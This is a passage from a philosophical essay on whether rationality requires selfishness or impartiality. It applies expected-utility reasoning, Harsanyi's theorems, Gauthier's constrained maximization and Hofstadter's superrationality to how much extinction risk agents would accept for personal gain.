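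Foot treated self-interest and morality differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she still believed in 1972 that people who lack any desire for their own good are irrational. She later gave up her view of morality as well. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that standards of good reasoning depend on the kind of creature reasoning, and that people who ignore what human beings need reason badly. A selfish gambler might be defective by that standard, but the gambler could still ask why she should care about being a good specimen of her species, much as Foot had earlier asked why anyone should care about etiquette.

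Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, thought that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive they already have, or could reach from their existing motives by sound deliberation. He called these internal reasons. The motives need not be selfish, and they include loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects as well as ordinary desires. A desire that rests on a false belief doesn't provide a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol in front of him, even if he thinks it is gin. A man who has no interest in his health, and would have none after informed reflection, has no internal reason to take the medicine he needs, though Williams thought people can seldom be sure that this is true of anyone.

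An external reason would be one that a person has regardless of their motives. In Williams's example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argued that if this is a reason, Owen must be able to act on it, so he must be able to acquire the motive by deliberating correctly. But deliberation has to start from something Owen already cares about. If it can lead him from there to the army, he had an internal reason all along. Otherwise, Williams saw no way for reasoning to produce the new motive, and he concluded that claims about external reasons are probably all false.

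On this view, the gambler has a reason to spare strangers only if something she already cares about gives her one. Almost everyone cares about something that does, such as a child who will outlive them, so Williams's theory excuses fewer people than it might seem to.

According to Hills (2008) in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Michael Smith agrees with most of Williams's account but thinks that rational deliberation includes making one's desires systematically justifiable, and that the resulting reasons make the same demands on everyone. Hills denies that rational deliberation has to include this step. Even if it does, it is hard to see why it should lead to concern for others, since a person who wants only her own welfare already has about as systematic a set of desires as anyone could.

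### Three agents who satisfy the same axioms

The consistency axioms of expected utility also leave the matter open. For example, a woman can choose ten extra good days for herself (outcome A), twelve for her daughter (B) or fifteen for a stranger (C). She weights each person's days and adds up the results. The last column of the table is for a case in which these three are the only people alive, each has 40 good years left, and only the woman would receive the one-off gain of 0.4 of a year.

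| Type of agent | Weights on self, daughter, stranger | Values of A, B, C | Order of preference | Acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | A, then B and C equally | 0.99% |
| Partial | 1, 1, 0.1 | 10, 12, 1.5 | B, A, C | 0.47% |
| Impartial | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 12, 15 | C, B, A | 0.33% |

All three agents satisfy the axioms if they rank lotteries by the expected value of these numbers. Their preferences are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because if one number is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third. As continuity requires, the partial agent is indifferent between A for certain and an 81% chance of B with C otherwise, and the impartial agent is indifferent between B for certain and a 40% chance of C with A otherwise. Mixing each option with an equal chance of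 getting nothing halves all the values and leaves their order unchanged, as independence requires.

Real people differ at least this much. One reader of Goetz's essay imagined a trustworthy being offering a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving every other sentient creature from death and unbearable suffering, in exchange for the certain death of the person who accepted. He said he would accept at once, and was shocked when another reader declined and supposed that most people would too. Both readers could have been consistent.

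### Would an ideally rational agent be impartial?

In another LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that ideal rationality does require impartiality. He compared a selfish person to someone who spends her pension savings early. She cannot now feel how much her older self will want the money, but this is only a limit on her perception, and an ideally rational agent would allow for it. He argued that she should allow for other people's preferences in the same way, since she cannot feel those either. He imagined two slaveholders, Jill and Jane, who both know that their slaves want freedom more than they themselves want comfort. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because her own weaker preference is the only one she can feel.

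His opponent first replied that agents who gave other people's preferences the same weight as their own would lose out to agents who didn't, and that a useful idea of rationality should not lead its followers to ruin. This was a bad reply because it makes rationality depend on who has power. The first participant answered that slaveholders could have defended their own decision theory in the same way.

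A later, better reply was that a preference affects what an agent does only if it is connected to the agent's planning. Evolution has partly connected people's plans to other people's preferences, which is why a slaveholder who freed his slaves might even end up more satisfied by his own standards. But nothing guarantees that every possible agent has such a connection. Jane's fault is cruelty rather than a factual mistake, because she knows exactly how much her slaves want to be free.

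The comparison with pensions is Nagel's parallel between other times and other people, and the same answer applies to it. Weighing everyone's preferences equally also raises a technical difficulty. The axioms don't fix the zero point or unit of each person's utility function, so they provide no way to tell whose preference is stronger. A person who wants to weigh preferences equally must first find another way to compare them.

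In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) extended the Humean view to artificial agents. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely capable machine might have the final goal of relieving suffering or of making as many paperclips as possible, and we could not tell which from its intelligence alone.

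In *Arguing orthogonality published form*, Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in three steps. He argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, that people who could build machines with human-level intelligence could give them an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligent agent people could build, directly or indirectly.

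The main objection comes from people who believe that moral truths motivate any rational agent who understands them. If a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths and necessarily be moved by them, many combinations of high intelligence and terrible goals would be impossible. But this objection depends on several claims all being true, including the one that Foot and Williams rejected. Bostrom could also accept that an agent unmoved by moral truth is not fully rational and still maintain his thesis, because such an agent might plan brilliantly. To refute him, a critic would have to show that an agent needs good goals to plan well, which is hard to believe because some ruthless people are clever.

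### Why rational does not mean selfish

Goetz made the opposite mistake, writing as though the axioms required a rational agent to be selfish, when they only allow it. Economists have encouraged this confusion by using "preference" both for whatever a person chooses and for whatever makes that person better off. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that if the two are the same by definition, everyone is an egoist however they behave. Under that definition, a man who gives away his last loaf must be better off without it, because he chose to give it away.

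Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, which he called sympathy and commitment. Someone feels sympathy if hearing about torture makes them sick and they would feel better if it stopped. If hearing about it does not make them feel worse, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves.

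Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The first boy is annoyed. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and when he says the small one, the second points out that he got it. Sen noted that the complaint would make no sense if the first boy had been willing to take the small apple out of sympathy, since he would be happy to see his friend enjoy the large one. It does make sense if he had been willing to take it out of politeness.

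The distinction matters for extinction because a person whose concern consists only of sympathy is still self-regarding. Other people's fortunes matter to her only through their effect on her own welfare. If everyone dies in the same instant, she will never grieve for them, so their deaths add nothing to her loss. Sympathy may even lead her to accept a larger risk. Suppose a new technology gives her 0.4 of a year's welfare directly and another 0.1 from seeing her daughter enjoy it. The additional 0.1 raises the largest risk she would accept from 0.99% to 1.23%.

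To count the other deaths as a loss, she has to care whether people live even if she will never know. Commitment can include this concern, and so can an ordinary wish that others do well, such as the one Foot described. A utility function, as decision theorists use the term, can represent either. Sen doubted that a single ranking of outcomes could capture people's commitments, and he suggested that people also rank the rankings they might have, as someone does when they wish they cared less about money.

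In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people who give money to strangers do so consistently. They asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other person in eight or more problems. The number of tokens and their value varied between problems. In one problem, a student had 40 tokens, each worth three points if kept and one point if given away. In another, the values were reversed.

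The experiment tested whether each student's choices were consistent with one another. A student would contradict himself if he gave away everything in the first problem, so that the other person got 40 points, and kept everything in the second, so that he got 40 points himself. In each problem he could have had the result he chose in the other and still had tokens left over, so no stable preference could explain both choices. Students choosing at random would usually have contradicted themselves at least once, but only 18 of the 176 did, and only three of those by more than a small margin.

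Even so, their preferences differed widely. About 23% of the students always kept everything. Another 14% always divided the points equally, and 6% gave every token to whichever person would get more points from it, which is how an impartial agent would behave if points measured welfare. The rest fell in between. All of these patterns can be perfectly consistent.

Andreoni and Miller's experiment used small sums, involved no uncertainty, and could not distinguish sympathy from commitment or from a wish to look generous to the experimenters. In 2007, John List found that only about half as many people gave anything in a similar game when they could also take a dollar from the other person. So the size of a gift in the laboratory is a poor guide to how much people care about strangers in general. Andreoni and Miller's result still refutes the idea that generosity must be irrational.

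### The national debt as evidence of selfishness

One of Goetz's two reasons for expecting agents to be selfish in practice was the United States national debt, which he said should convince anyone that people act in their own interest. He presumably meant that people who cared about later generations would not leave them the debt.

Robert Barro's *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974) models a society in which each parent cares about their own consumption and how well off their child will be. The child cares about the next child in the same way. Suppose the government borrows $1,000 for each parent at 3% interest and gives them the money, then taxes each child $2,427 after 30 years to repay the loan. A parent who was already planning to leave an inheritance can save the $1,000 at the same rate, and it will grow to $2,427. The parent adds this to the inheritance and the child uses it to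 pay the tax, so neither consumes more or less than before. A country of such parents could therefore have a very large national debt without any change in consumption.

Actual parents do not fully offset the debt. In *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff (1997) studied American parents who were already giving money to their grown children. In a fully altruistic family, moving a dollar of income from child to parent should lead the parent to give the child a dollar more. They estimated an increase of about 13 cents. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles (2006) found that households spent 20 to 40% of their 2001 tax rebates on everyday goods within three months.

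This is good evidence against Barro's model as a description of most families, but much weaker evidence that parents are selfish. Some households spend a rebate because they are short of cash and cannot borrow, and few people work out their children's future taxes. Parents may also expect their children to be richer than themselves. Some parents would probably like to consume at their children's expense, and public debt lets them do so without asking the children, but even these parents may give their children's welfare some weight.

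Giving modest weight to a child's utility can noticeably lower the risk a parent will accept. Suppose, as in Barro's model, that each parent gives the child's utility half the weight of their own welfare, and that every generation's own welfare is worth 40. The parent's total utility $U$ is then $40 + 0.5U$, which makes it 80. The acceptable risk for a one-off gain of 0.4, enjoyed only by the parent, falls from 0.99% to 0.50%. It only halves, even though the parent indirectly cares about an endless line of descendants, because the weight shrinks with every generation.

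Goetz also argued that people who counted benefits to future generations would support massive eugenics programs. But people who care about others have reason to oppose such programs because of the harm to those subjected to them. He then challenged readers to say whether they had ever bought themselves something instead of paying for vaccines or mosquito nets. Someone who has done so is not impartial, but may still care about others. One reader objected that most people are neither entirely selfish nor entirely selfless.

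### Do selfish agents win?

Goetz's other reason was that selfish agents will outcompete unselfish ones. W. D. Hamilton had explained in 1964, in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour*, why this is false of natural selection. A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, because they are likely to carry copies of it. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is that selection favors helping when

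$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. For full siblings $r$ is one half, and for first cousins it is one eighth.

Suppose a bird with a rare gene for helping gives up one chick of her own to help her sister raise three more. Each of her own chicks has a one-half chance of inheriting the gene, so she gives up half a copy on average. Each of her sister's chicks has a one-quarter chance of carrying it, so three of them add three quarters of a copy on average. The gene spreads, as the rule predicts, since ½ × 3 is more than 1. If she did the same for a cousin, the gene would decline, since ⅛ × 3 is less than 1. It would spread only if the cousin raised more than eight extra chicks.

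So selection does not generally favor selfishness, and a parent who cared nothing for her children would usually leave fewer descendants than one who cared about them. Goetz half admitted this elsewhere in his essay, writing that evolution encourages agents to value ancestry and continuity. Selection can also favor helping unrelated individuals likely to return the favor. Selection acts on behavior, whatever the motive, and a sincere wish for a friend to do well may produce helpful behavior more reliably than constant calculation.

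Neither kin selection nor reciprocity obviously favors equal concern for everyone. Distant strangers are barely more related to a person than anyone else in the population, and people who will live in a thousand years cannot return favors. Some people nevertheless give a kidney to a stranger. Their concern may have grown, with help from culture and reflection, out of feelings that evolved in small groups of relatives and friends, and it can be real even if it does not increase their number of descendants.

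Goetz's case is stronger on extinction itself than his general claim suggests. Selection works through differences in how many descendants individuals leave, and extinction leaves no such differences. An inherited tendency to take gambles that give the gambler 1% more offspring, at a small risk of killing everybody, would spread as long as no gamble failed. Starting from 1% of the population, people with this tendency would make up about 2.7% after a hundred generations. If a gamble failed, cautious people would die too. Catastrophes that kill only one group are different, because more careful groups survive to replace it, and caution learned or inherited in that way might extend to larger dangers.

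But Goetz went further and wrote that if rational agents are not selfish, then they are unfit, as though this counted against the claim. Fitness measures how many descendants an organism leaves, and a rational agent need not want any. Couples who use contraception because they want two children rather than six are less fit than they could be, but few people would call them irrational.

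## Reaching impartial concern from self-interest

Becoming more rational won't necessarily make a selfish person refuse the gamble, so some economists and philosophers have let her care only about her own life but changed her situation. She might not know which person she is, she might need other people's cooperation, or she might know that others will reason exactly as she does. Looking after herself could then lead her to choose as an impartial person would.

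### Choosing without knowing who one is

The economist John Harsanyi (1953) asked in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* what a person would choose for a society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* that he presented what economists now call the impartial observer theorem in only a few lines.

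Suppose a society has only two members, Ann and Bob. Under one arrangement Ann gets 60 good years and Bob gets 20. Under another they get 38 each. An observer has an equal chance of turning out to be either of them. If her utility is the number of good years she gets, the unequal arrangement has an expected utility of ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = 40 and the equal one has 38, so she chooses the unequal one. In a society of $n$ people she has a $1/n$ chance of being each of them, so her expected utility is the average utility of the members. If the number of people is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total.

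The observer has to imagine having Ann's tastes as well as Ann's circumstances. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) states as a separate principle that, on the assumption that she will be Ann, the observer must rank prospects by how good they are for Ann. Otherwise an observer who hated apples would give too little weight to Ann's love of them. The observer must also make a harder comparison, between being Ann with an apple and being Bob with a strawberry.

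Now suppose Ann and Bob each have 40 good years left, and Ann is offered the one-off gain of 0.4 for herself alone. Ann would accept a risk of extinction of up to 0.99%. The observer's expected utility would rise from 40 to 40.2, so the observer would accept a risk of at most 0.2/40.2, or 0.50%. If Bob received the same gain too, the observer's limit would be 0.99%.

John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he denied that people in this position should rely on probabilities. He thought they would choose principles that make the worst social position as good as possible. Applied literally to the gamble, this rule forbids even the smallest risk of extinction if everyone would otherwise have a future worth living. Harsanyi objected that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a far better job in another city because she might die on the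 flight there. Rawls could answer that he meant his rule only for a society's basic institutions.

*Generalized utilitarianism and Harsanyi's impartial observer* (2010) questions another assumption, that the observer should treat the chance of being a particular person the same way as the chances that person faces in life. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Ann and Bob need it equally. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin, because the observer has a half chance of getting it either way. Many people think the coin is fairer. An observer who treats the two kinds of chance differently can agree with them.

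A more serious problem is that Ann knows who she is. She can admit that she would have refused a 0.99% risk before learning who she was, and still accept it now. This doesn't refute Harsanyi, because he was explaining what moral judgments are. But his observer is impartial only because she doesn't know who she is, and Ann has no selfish reason to pretend that she lacks this knowledge too.

### Adding up individual preferences

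Harsanyi's other argument does without the imaginary ignorance. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he considered a social preference, meaning a ranking of outcomes and lotteries by how good they are for society as a whole. In the stronger form that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, his aggregation theorem assumes that:

1. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
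2. The social preference satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it as well.

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The proof is short for two people. Write $W(a,b)$ for the social utility of an outcome worth $a$ to Ann and $b$ to Bob, and set $W(0,0)$ at zero. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob $b$, and tails gives them both nothing. In the other, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob nothing, and tails gives Bob $b$ and Ann nothing. Ann has a half chance of $a$ in both, and Bob has a half chance of $b$ in both. Neither minds which toss takes place, so society must be indifferent:

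$$\tfrac12 W(a,b) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,b).$$

Hence $W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b)$. When Bob is unaffected, society must rank lotteries exactly as Ann does, so $W(a,0)$ must be her utility multiplied by a positive weight. Similarly, $W(0,b)$ must be Bob's utility multiplied by a positive weight.

The theorem allows unequal weights. The partial woman, who gave a stranger's days a tenth of the weight she gave her own, satisfies all three assumptions. The selfish woman satisfies the first two but violates the third, because she doesn't care when a stranger gains and nobody loses. So the theorem excludes complete indifference to others, but only because its third assumption is that their gains count.

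Giving everyone equal weight requires a further principle. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, adds an axiom of anonymity, which requires society to treat everyone's utility alike once it can be measured in a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a similar principle, that swapping two people's levels of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Both principles assume that one person's welfare can be compared with another's. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if such comparisons were possible, even without enough facts to make them objectively. However the comparisons are made, the argument assumes impartiality. Harsanyi adds a reason to sum people's utilities once they all count. Sidgwick had taken summing for granted, and Korsgaard rejected it.

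The coin tosses also have an uncomfortable consequence for extinction. Each person has a 1% chance of dying whether there is a 1% chance that everyone alive dies or a certainty that 1% of the population, chosen at random, dies. If people care only about their own survival, nobody prefers one to the other, and by the third assumption they are equally bad. Most people would think the 1% chance of everyone dying is worse. They may be thinking of later generations, whom the theorem leaves out, or they may want others to survive them, in which case they are not indifferent between the two.

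The third assumption is also doubtful when people are wrong about the risks. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves cites the objection that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. If everyone wanted a new technology because they underestimated its danger by a factor of a thousand, their agreement would be a poor reason to build it.

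### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and later John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that represent choices between lotteries. Those numbers can rank outcomes in the same order as welfare does without matching the size of the differences in welfare between them.

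The two arrangements for Ann and Bob show why this matters. If utility is the number of good years, 60 and 20 give a higher total than 38 and 38. If utility is the square root of that number, the unequal arrangement has a total of 12.22 and the equal one has 12.33. Society then prefers the equal arrangement, although it contains four fewer good years, because an extra year counts for more when it goes to someone with few. This is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, and it satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions as well as maximizing total good years does.

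Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to follow utilitarian advice while refusing to call the numbers welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had good grounds for resisting it. If someone says one cube is twice as big as another, they might mean twice the width, surface area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She argues that earlier utilitarians' talk of amounts of welfare was similarly indeterminate. If so, Harsanyi was free to make it precise by using preferences over lotteries, and he overlooked no other exact quantity.

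This reply is fairly convincing for happiness, which has no obvious unit, but less so for the standard case, where good years provide a scale that doesn't come from lotteries. Greaves could answer that years measure time, not how much that time is worth to someone.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that Harsanyi needs an extra premise to reach utilitarianism, but point out that even without it, his theorem ties attitudes to risk and inequality together. Given impartiality, if 38 good years for certain are better for a person than an even chance of 60 or 20, then it is also better for society if everyone gets 38 years than if half get 60 and half get 20. If everyone has the same prospects, society should also accept exactly the risk of extinction that each person would accept for a gain they all share.

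### Gauthier and the disposition to cooperate

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people who know who they are should become the kind of people who keep fair agreements. His main test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game that grew out of an experiment at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the story about prison sentences to Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists.

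In the version that Hofstadter (1985) used in *Metamagical Themas*, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The hundred selfish gamblers from Hare's test are in a similar position. If each gamble carries a 0.9% risk, gambling is slightly better for each of them, whatever the others do, because 99.1% of 40.4 years is a little more than 40. But if they all gamble, each can expect about 16 years instead of 40.

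Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for herself at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she benefits, and defects against the rest. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would get $3 from one another and straightforward maximizers would get $1 from everybody, so a person would do better as a constrained maximizer.

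People are not transparent, though. Gauthier called them translucent, since others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, $p$ the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and $q$ the chance that one mistakes a straightforward maximizer for her own kind and is exploited. In all other meetings both people defect. The average payoffs are then:

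- constrained maximizer: $1 + 2rp - (1-r)q$
- straightforward maximizer: $1 + 4rq$

Being constrained pays if

$$\frac{p}{q} > 2 + \frac{1-r}{2r}.$$

If half the population are constrained maximizers, successful recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation. This leaves out cases where a constrained maximizer recognizes another but is not recognized in return, and so gets nothing. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, allows for this kind of accidental exploitation, as does the last column of the table, which assumes that constrained maximizers judge everyone independently and with equal accuracy.

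| Constrained maximizers in the population | Ratio of $p$ to $q$ that must be exceeded | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 63% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 68% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 86% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 98% |

People who know each other well might manage 68%, but hardly anyone could manage 98% with strangers. So the disposition can be advantageous where it is already common, but it is very hard to establish where it is rare. Straightforward maximizers also have strong reason to learn to look trustworthy.

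Franssen also objected that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also deciding what kind of people to be, she can't treat their dispositions as fixed. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* calls full transparency logically inconsistent. For example, if one player always copies what she sees the other is about to do, and he always does the opposite of what he sees she is about to do, no pair of actions fits both rules. Partial transparency avoids this problem. Capraro and Halpern (2016) model players who believe that others may notice if they switch to defecting, perhaps because they look guilty.

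Even if a constrained maximizer benefits from her disposition, she may not benefit from acting on it. Once her partner has cooperated, she would get $5 by defecting and only $3 by keeping her word. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. Parfit had already given a counterexample, in which a man facing an armed robber might rationally take a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. What he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit's objection seems right. Gauthier has shown that selfish people may have reason to become trustworthy, but not that each trustworthy act serves their interests.

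His solution also works poorly for extinction risks. A constrained maximizer protects herself by refusing to cooperate with people she doesn't trust. But when she declines to risk everyone's lives, reckless people benefit as much as careful ones, and she can't exclude them. Her only possible response is to take the 0.9% gamble herself, for an expected gain of about two weeks. Selfish people in this position would do better to agree on inspections and penalties before anyone gambles, if they can enforce them.

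### Cooperating with people who reason alike

Hofstadter, a computer scientist, thought that sufficiently rational people would cooperate without enforcement and without knowing one another's characters. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to make a single choice, C to cooperate or D to defect, that would apply in a game with each of the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D, while a lone defector would get $95. He told them not to consult anyone and to aim only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

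He expected them to cooperate. He reasoned that an argument is valid for everyone or for no one, just as two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So if reason settles the question, all rational players will give the same answer. The only possible results are then $57 each if all cooperate and $19 each if all defect, and a rational player who realizes this will cooperate. Hofstadter called such players superrational.

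Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated, one of whom had tossed a coin to decide, earned $15 each. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could find no justification for it. He reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he could treat the others' choices as fixed, and defecting was then better for him.

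Nagel was reasoning as causal decision theory recommends. This theory tells people to compare options by what each would cause, and one player's letter has no effect on what the others write. Evidential decision theory tells people to compare options by what they could expect if they learned that they had chosen each one. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability $s$ that another player will make the same choice as she does. She can expect $3s$ dollars from that player if she cooperates and $s + 5(1-s)$ if she defects, so on this theory she should cooperate if $s$ is more than 5/7, or about 71%. A causal decision theorist would defect even if $s$ were 100%.

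The LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* connects the idea with timeless decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if her choice determined the result of all reasoning like hers. Philosophers disagree about all of these theories. Hofstadter's premise that rational people reach the same answer doesn't show which theory is right, because causal decision theorists accept it and conclude that all rational people defect.

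If superrationality is sound, each of the hundred gamblers would treat her choice as a choice for all of them and accept a risk $r$ only if $(1-r)^{100} \times 40.4$ is at least 40. Her acceptable risk falls from 0.99% to about 0.01%. A person who counted the welfare of all hundred equally, and considered a gain for only one of them, would arrive at almost the same figure. But the superrational gambler reaches it without caring about the others, and only because they face the same choice. If only one person can gamble, she has nobody to cooperate with, and her acceptable risk goes back to 0.99% however many people she endangers.

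### People who do not yet exist

Self-interested bargaining fails most completely as a basis for concern for the unborn. In Gauthier's theory, people accept limits on what they do because others accept limits in return. People who don't exist yet can't offer or threaten anything, so the living have no selfish reason to bargain with them. Gauthier accepted that the unborn, like animals, fall outside a morality of mutual benefit.

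He tried to soften this by noting that generations overlap. The old cooperate with the young, who will one day cooperate with people not yet born, and this links each generation indirectly to all later ones. These links might protect pensions or forests, and might even protect later generations from a poison that made everyone sterile, since today's young people will need care in old age. But they give no further reason to prevent sudden extinction, because nobody would be left to need care. The young would object to losing the 60 years they have left, but they have no bargaining reason to object to the loss of the centuries after that.

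Superrationality does little better, because it works most naturally when everyone faces the same choice. Fourny (2017) compares it with other theories for symmetric games and contrasts those games with asymmetric ones. The relation between generations is very asymmetric, since the living can prevent later people from existing but can't be affected by them. A selfish woman might think that her restraint is evidence that her descendants will show restraint too, but she will be dead by then and gain nothing from it. Her ancestors' restraint did benefit her, but she already knows that their gambles didn't end the world.

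Harsanyi's observer can take the unborn into account only if she might turn out to be one of them. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 40 good years left and would receive the gain of 0.4. If there is no extinction, two more people will be born and have 80 good years each.

An observer who is sure to be Ann or Bob accepts a risk of 0.99%. If she instead has an equal chance of being any of the four, and counts never existing as zero, her expected utility is 60 without the gain and 60.2 with it, so she accepts a risk of only 0.33%. The second case leads to the total view, on which extra people with good lives make an outcome better. The first case is closer to a person-affecting view, on which nobody loses by never being born.

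Harsanyi's original wording, an equal chance of being anyone in the society, suggests a lottery among only the people who live under each option, which gives strange results. Suppose Ann and Bob have already had 40 good years each, and ten people will come after them with 30 good years each. If everyone dies now, the average life has 40 good years. If nobody dies early, the average over all twelve people is about 38. The observer would therefore prefer extinction, even though all twelve people would have lives worth living.

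Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, work out the version that includes possible people. If there are infinitely many possible people, the observer can't have an equal chance of being each of them. They therefore give everyone the same chance of being selected if their generation exists, which works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. They set the utility of never existing at zero and conclude that the observer should maximize the sum of every generation's utility, weighted by the probability that the generation exists, so later people count for less only because they may never live.

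They treat asteroids, supervolcanoes and other background dangers as beyond human control, but they let policy change the size of each generation. One can therefore extend their rule to a gamble that might reduce the size of every later generation to zero. The rule still depends on including possible people in the lottery and on setting the value of never existing at zero. The observer's self-interest can't justify either decision, because she has no interests to consult until she knows who she might be.

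## Putting other people's welfare into the calculation

The woman who chose among extra good days for herself, her daughter and a stranger weighted each person's days and added up the results. The same method works for any number of people. If $w_i$ is person $i$'s own welfare and $a_{ij}$ is the weight she gives to person $j$'s welfare, her utility is

$$U_i = w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\,w_j.$$

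The weights are all zero for a self-regarding agent and all one for an impartial agent.

The sum represents only what one person wants. In the LessWrong discussion *Existential risk for non-consequentialists*, a commenter said they would rather live in a world where a friend is having a pleasant experience, but denied that anyone can add different people's utilities like apples. Someone who agrees can still use the formula, because the weights just record how much she would give up for each person.

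### Counting the same welfare twice

Goetz described altruists as adding up everyone else's utility. "Welfare" would have been a better word, because the utility of people who care about others already includes other people's welfare.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have 40 good years left and are fond of each other. Bob gives Ann's welfare half the weight of his own, so his utility is $w_B + \tfrac12 w_A$. Ann wants to count Bob as her equal, but she adds his utility to her own welfare when she should add his welfare. Her total is

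$$w_A + \left(w_B + \tfrac12 w_A\right) = 1\tfrac12\,w_A + w_B.$$

Ann counts her own welfare once directly and half as much again through Bob's affection for her. A one-off gain of 0.4 for Ann alone then adds 0.6 to a total of 100, when it should add 0.4 to a total of 80. Her acceptable risk comes out at 0.60% instead of 0.50%, so she favors herself merely because Bob is fond of her.

If Bob also counts Ann's utility and not just her welfare, some of her welfare is counted again in her own utility through his. With weights of one half on both sides, this adds a quarter of her welfare, then a sixteenth, and so on, so her utility is $\tfrac43 w_A + \tfrac23 w_B$. This does not affect Ann's choices, since Bob's welfare still gets half as much weight as hers. But if each gives the other's utility full weight, there is no solution, because Ann's utility would have to be 40 more than Bob's and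 Bob's 40 more than Ann's. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when utilities that depend on one another yield definite preferences. For two people who care about each other, they do if the product of the two weights is less than one.

The distortion can be much larger in a big population. If a million fans each give a singer's welfare a thousandth of the weight of their own, adding up everyone's utility counts the singer 1,001 times and a hermit once. Weighting other people's utility is not always a mistake, though. Parents in Barro's model care about their child's utility, and through it about their grandchildren. They would make a mistake only if they then added the grandchildren separately, after already counting all their concern for them.

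Economists face the same problem when they value public projects. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) imagines two people who could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 to have an extra room and another $50 for the other to have one, so the benefits seem to total $300, more than the extra rent. But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, and each also cares about the other's loss. The $300 total includes their concern for each other's benefits, but the $250 leaves out their concern for each other's costs. Since each values the other's dollar at half of their own, counting that concern fully raises the benefits from $200 to $300 and the cost from $250 to $375, so they should still turn down the larger apartment.

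### Why adding people can leave the answer unchanged

A gamble with extinction works in the same way if everyone shares the gain. Suppose success raises everybody's welfare by the proportion $g$ and failure kills everybody. Write $S$ for the weighted sum of everyone's welfare, including the agent's own. Without the gamble, the agent's utility is $S$. If the gamble succeeds, it is $(1+g)S$. With extinction at zero, the acceptable risk is

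$$r^* = \frac{(1+g)S - S}{(1+g)S} = \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

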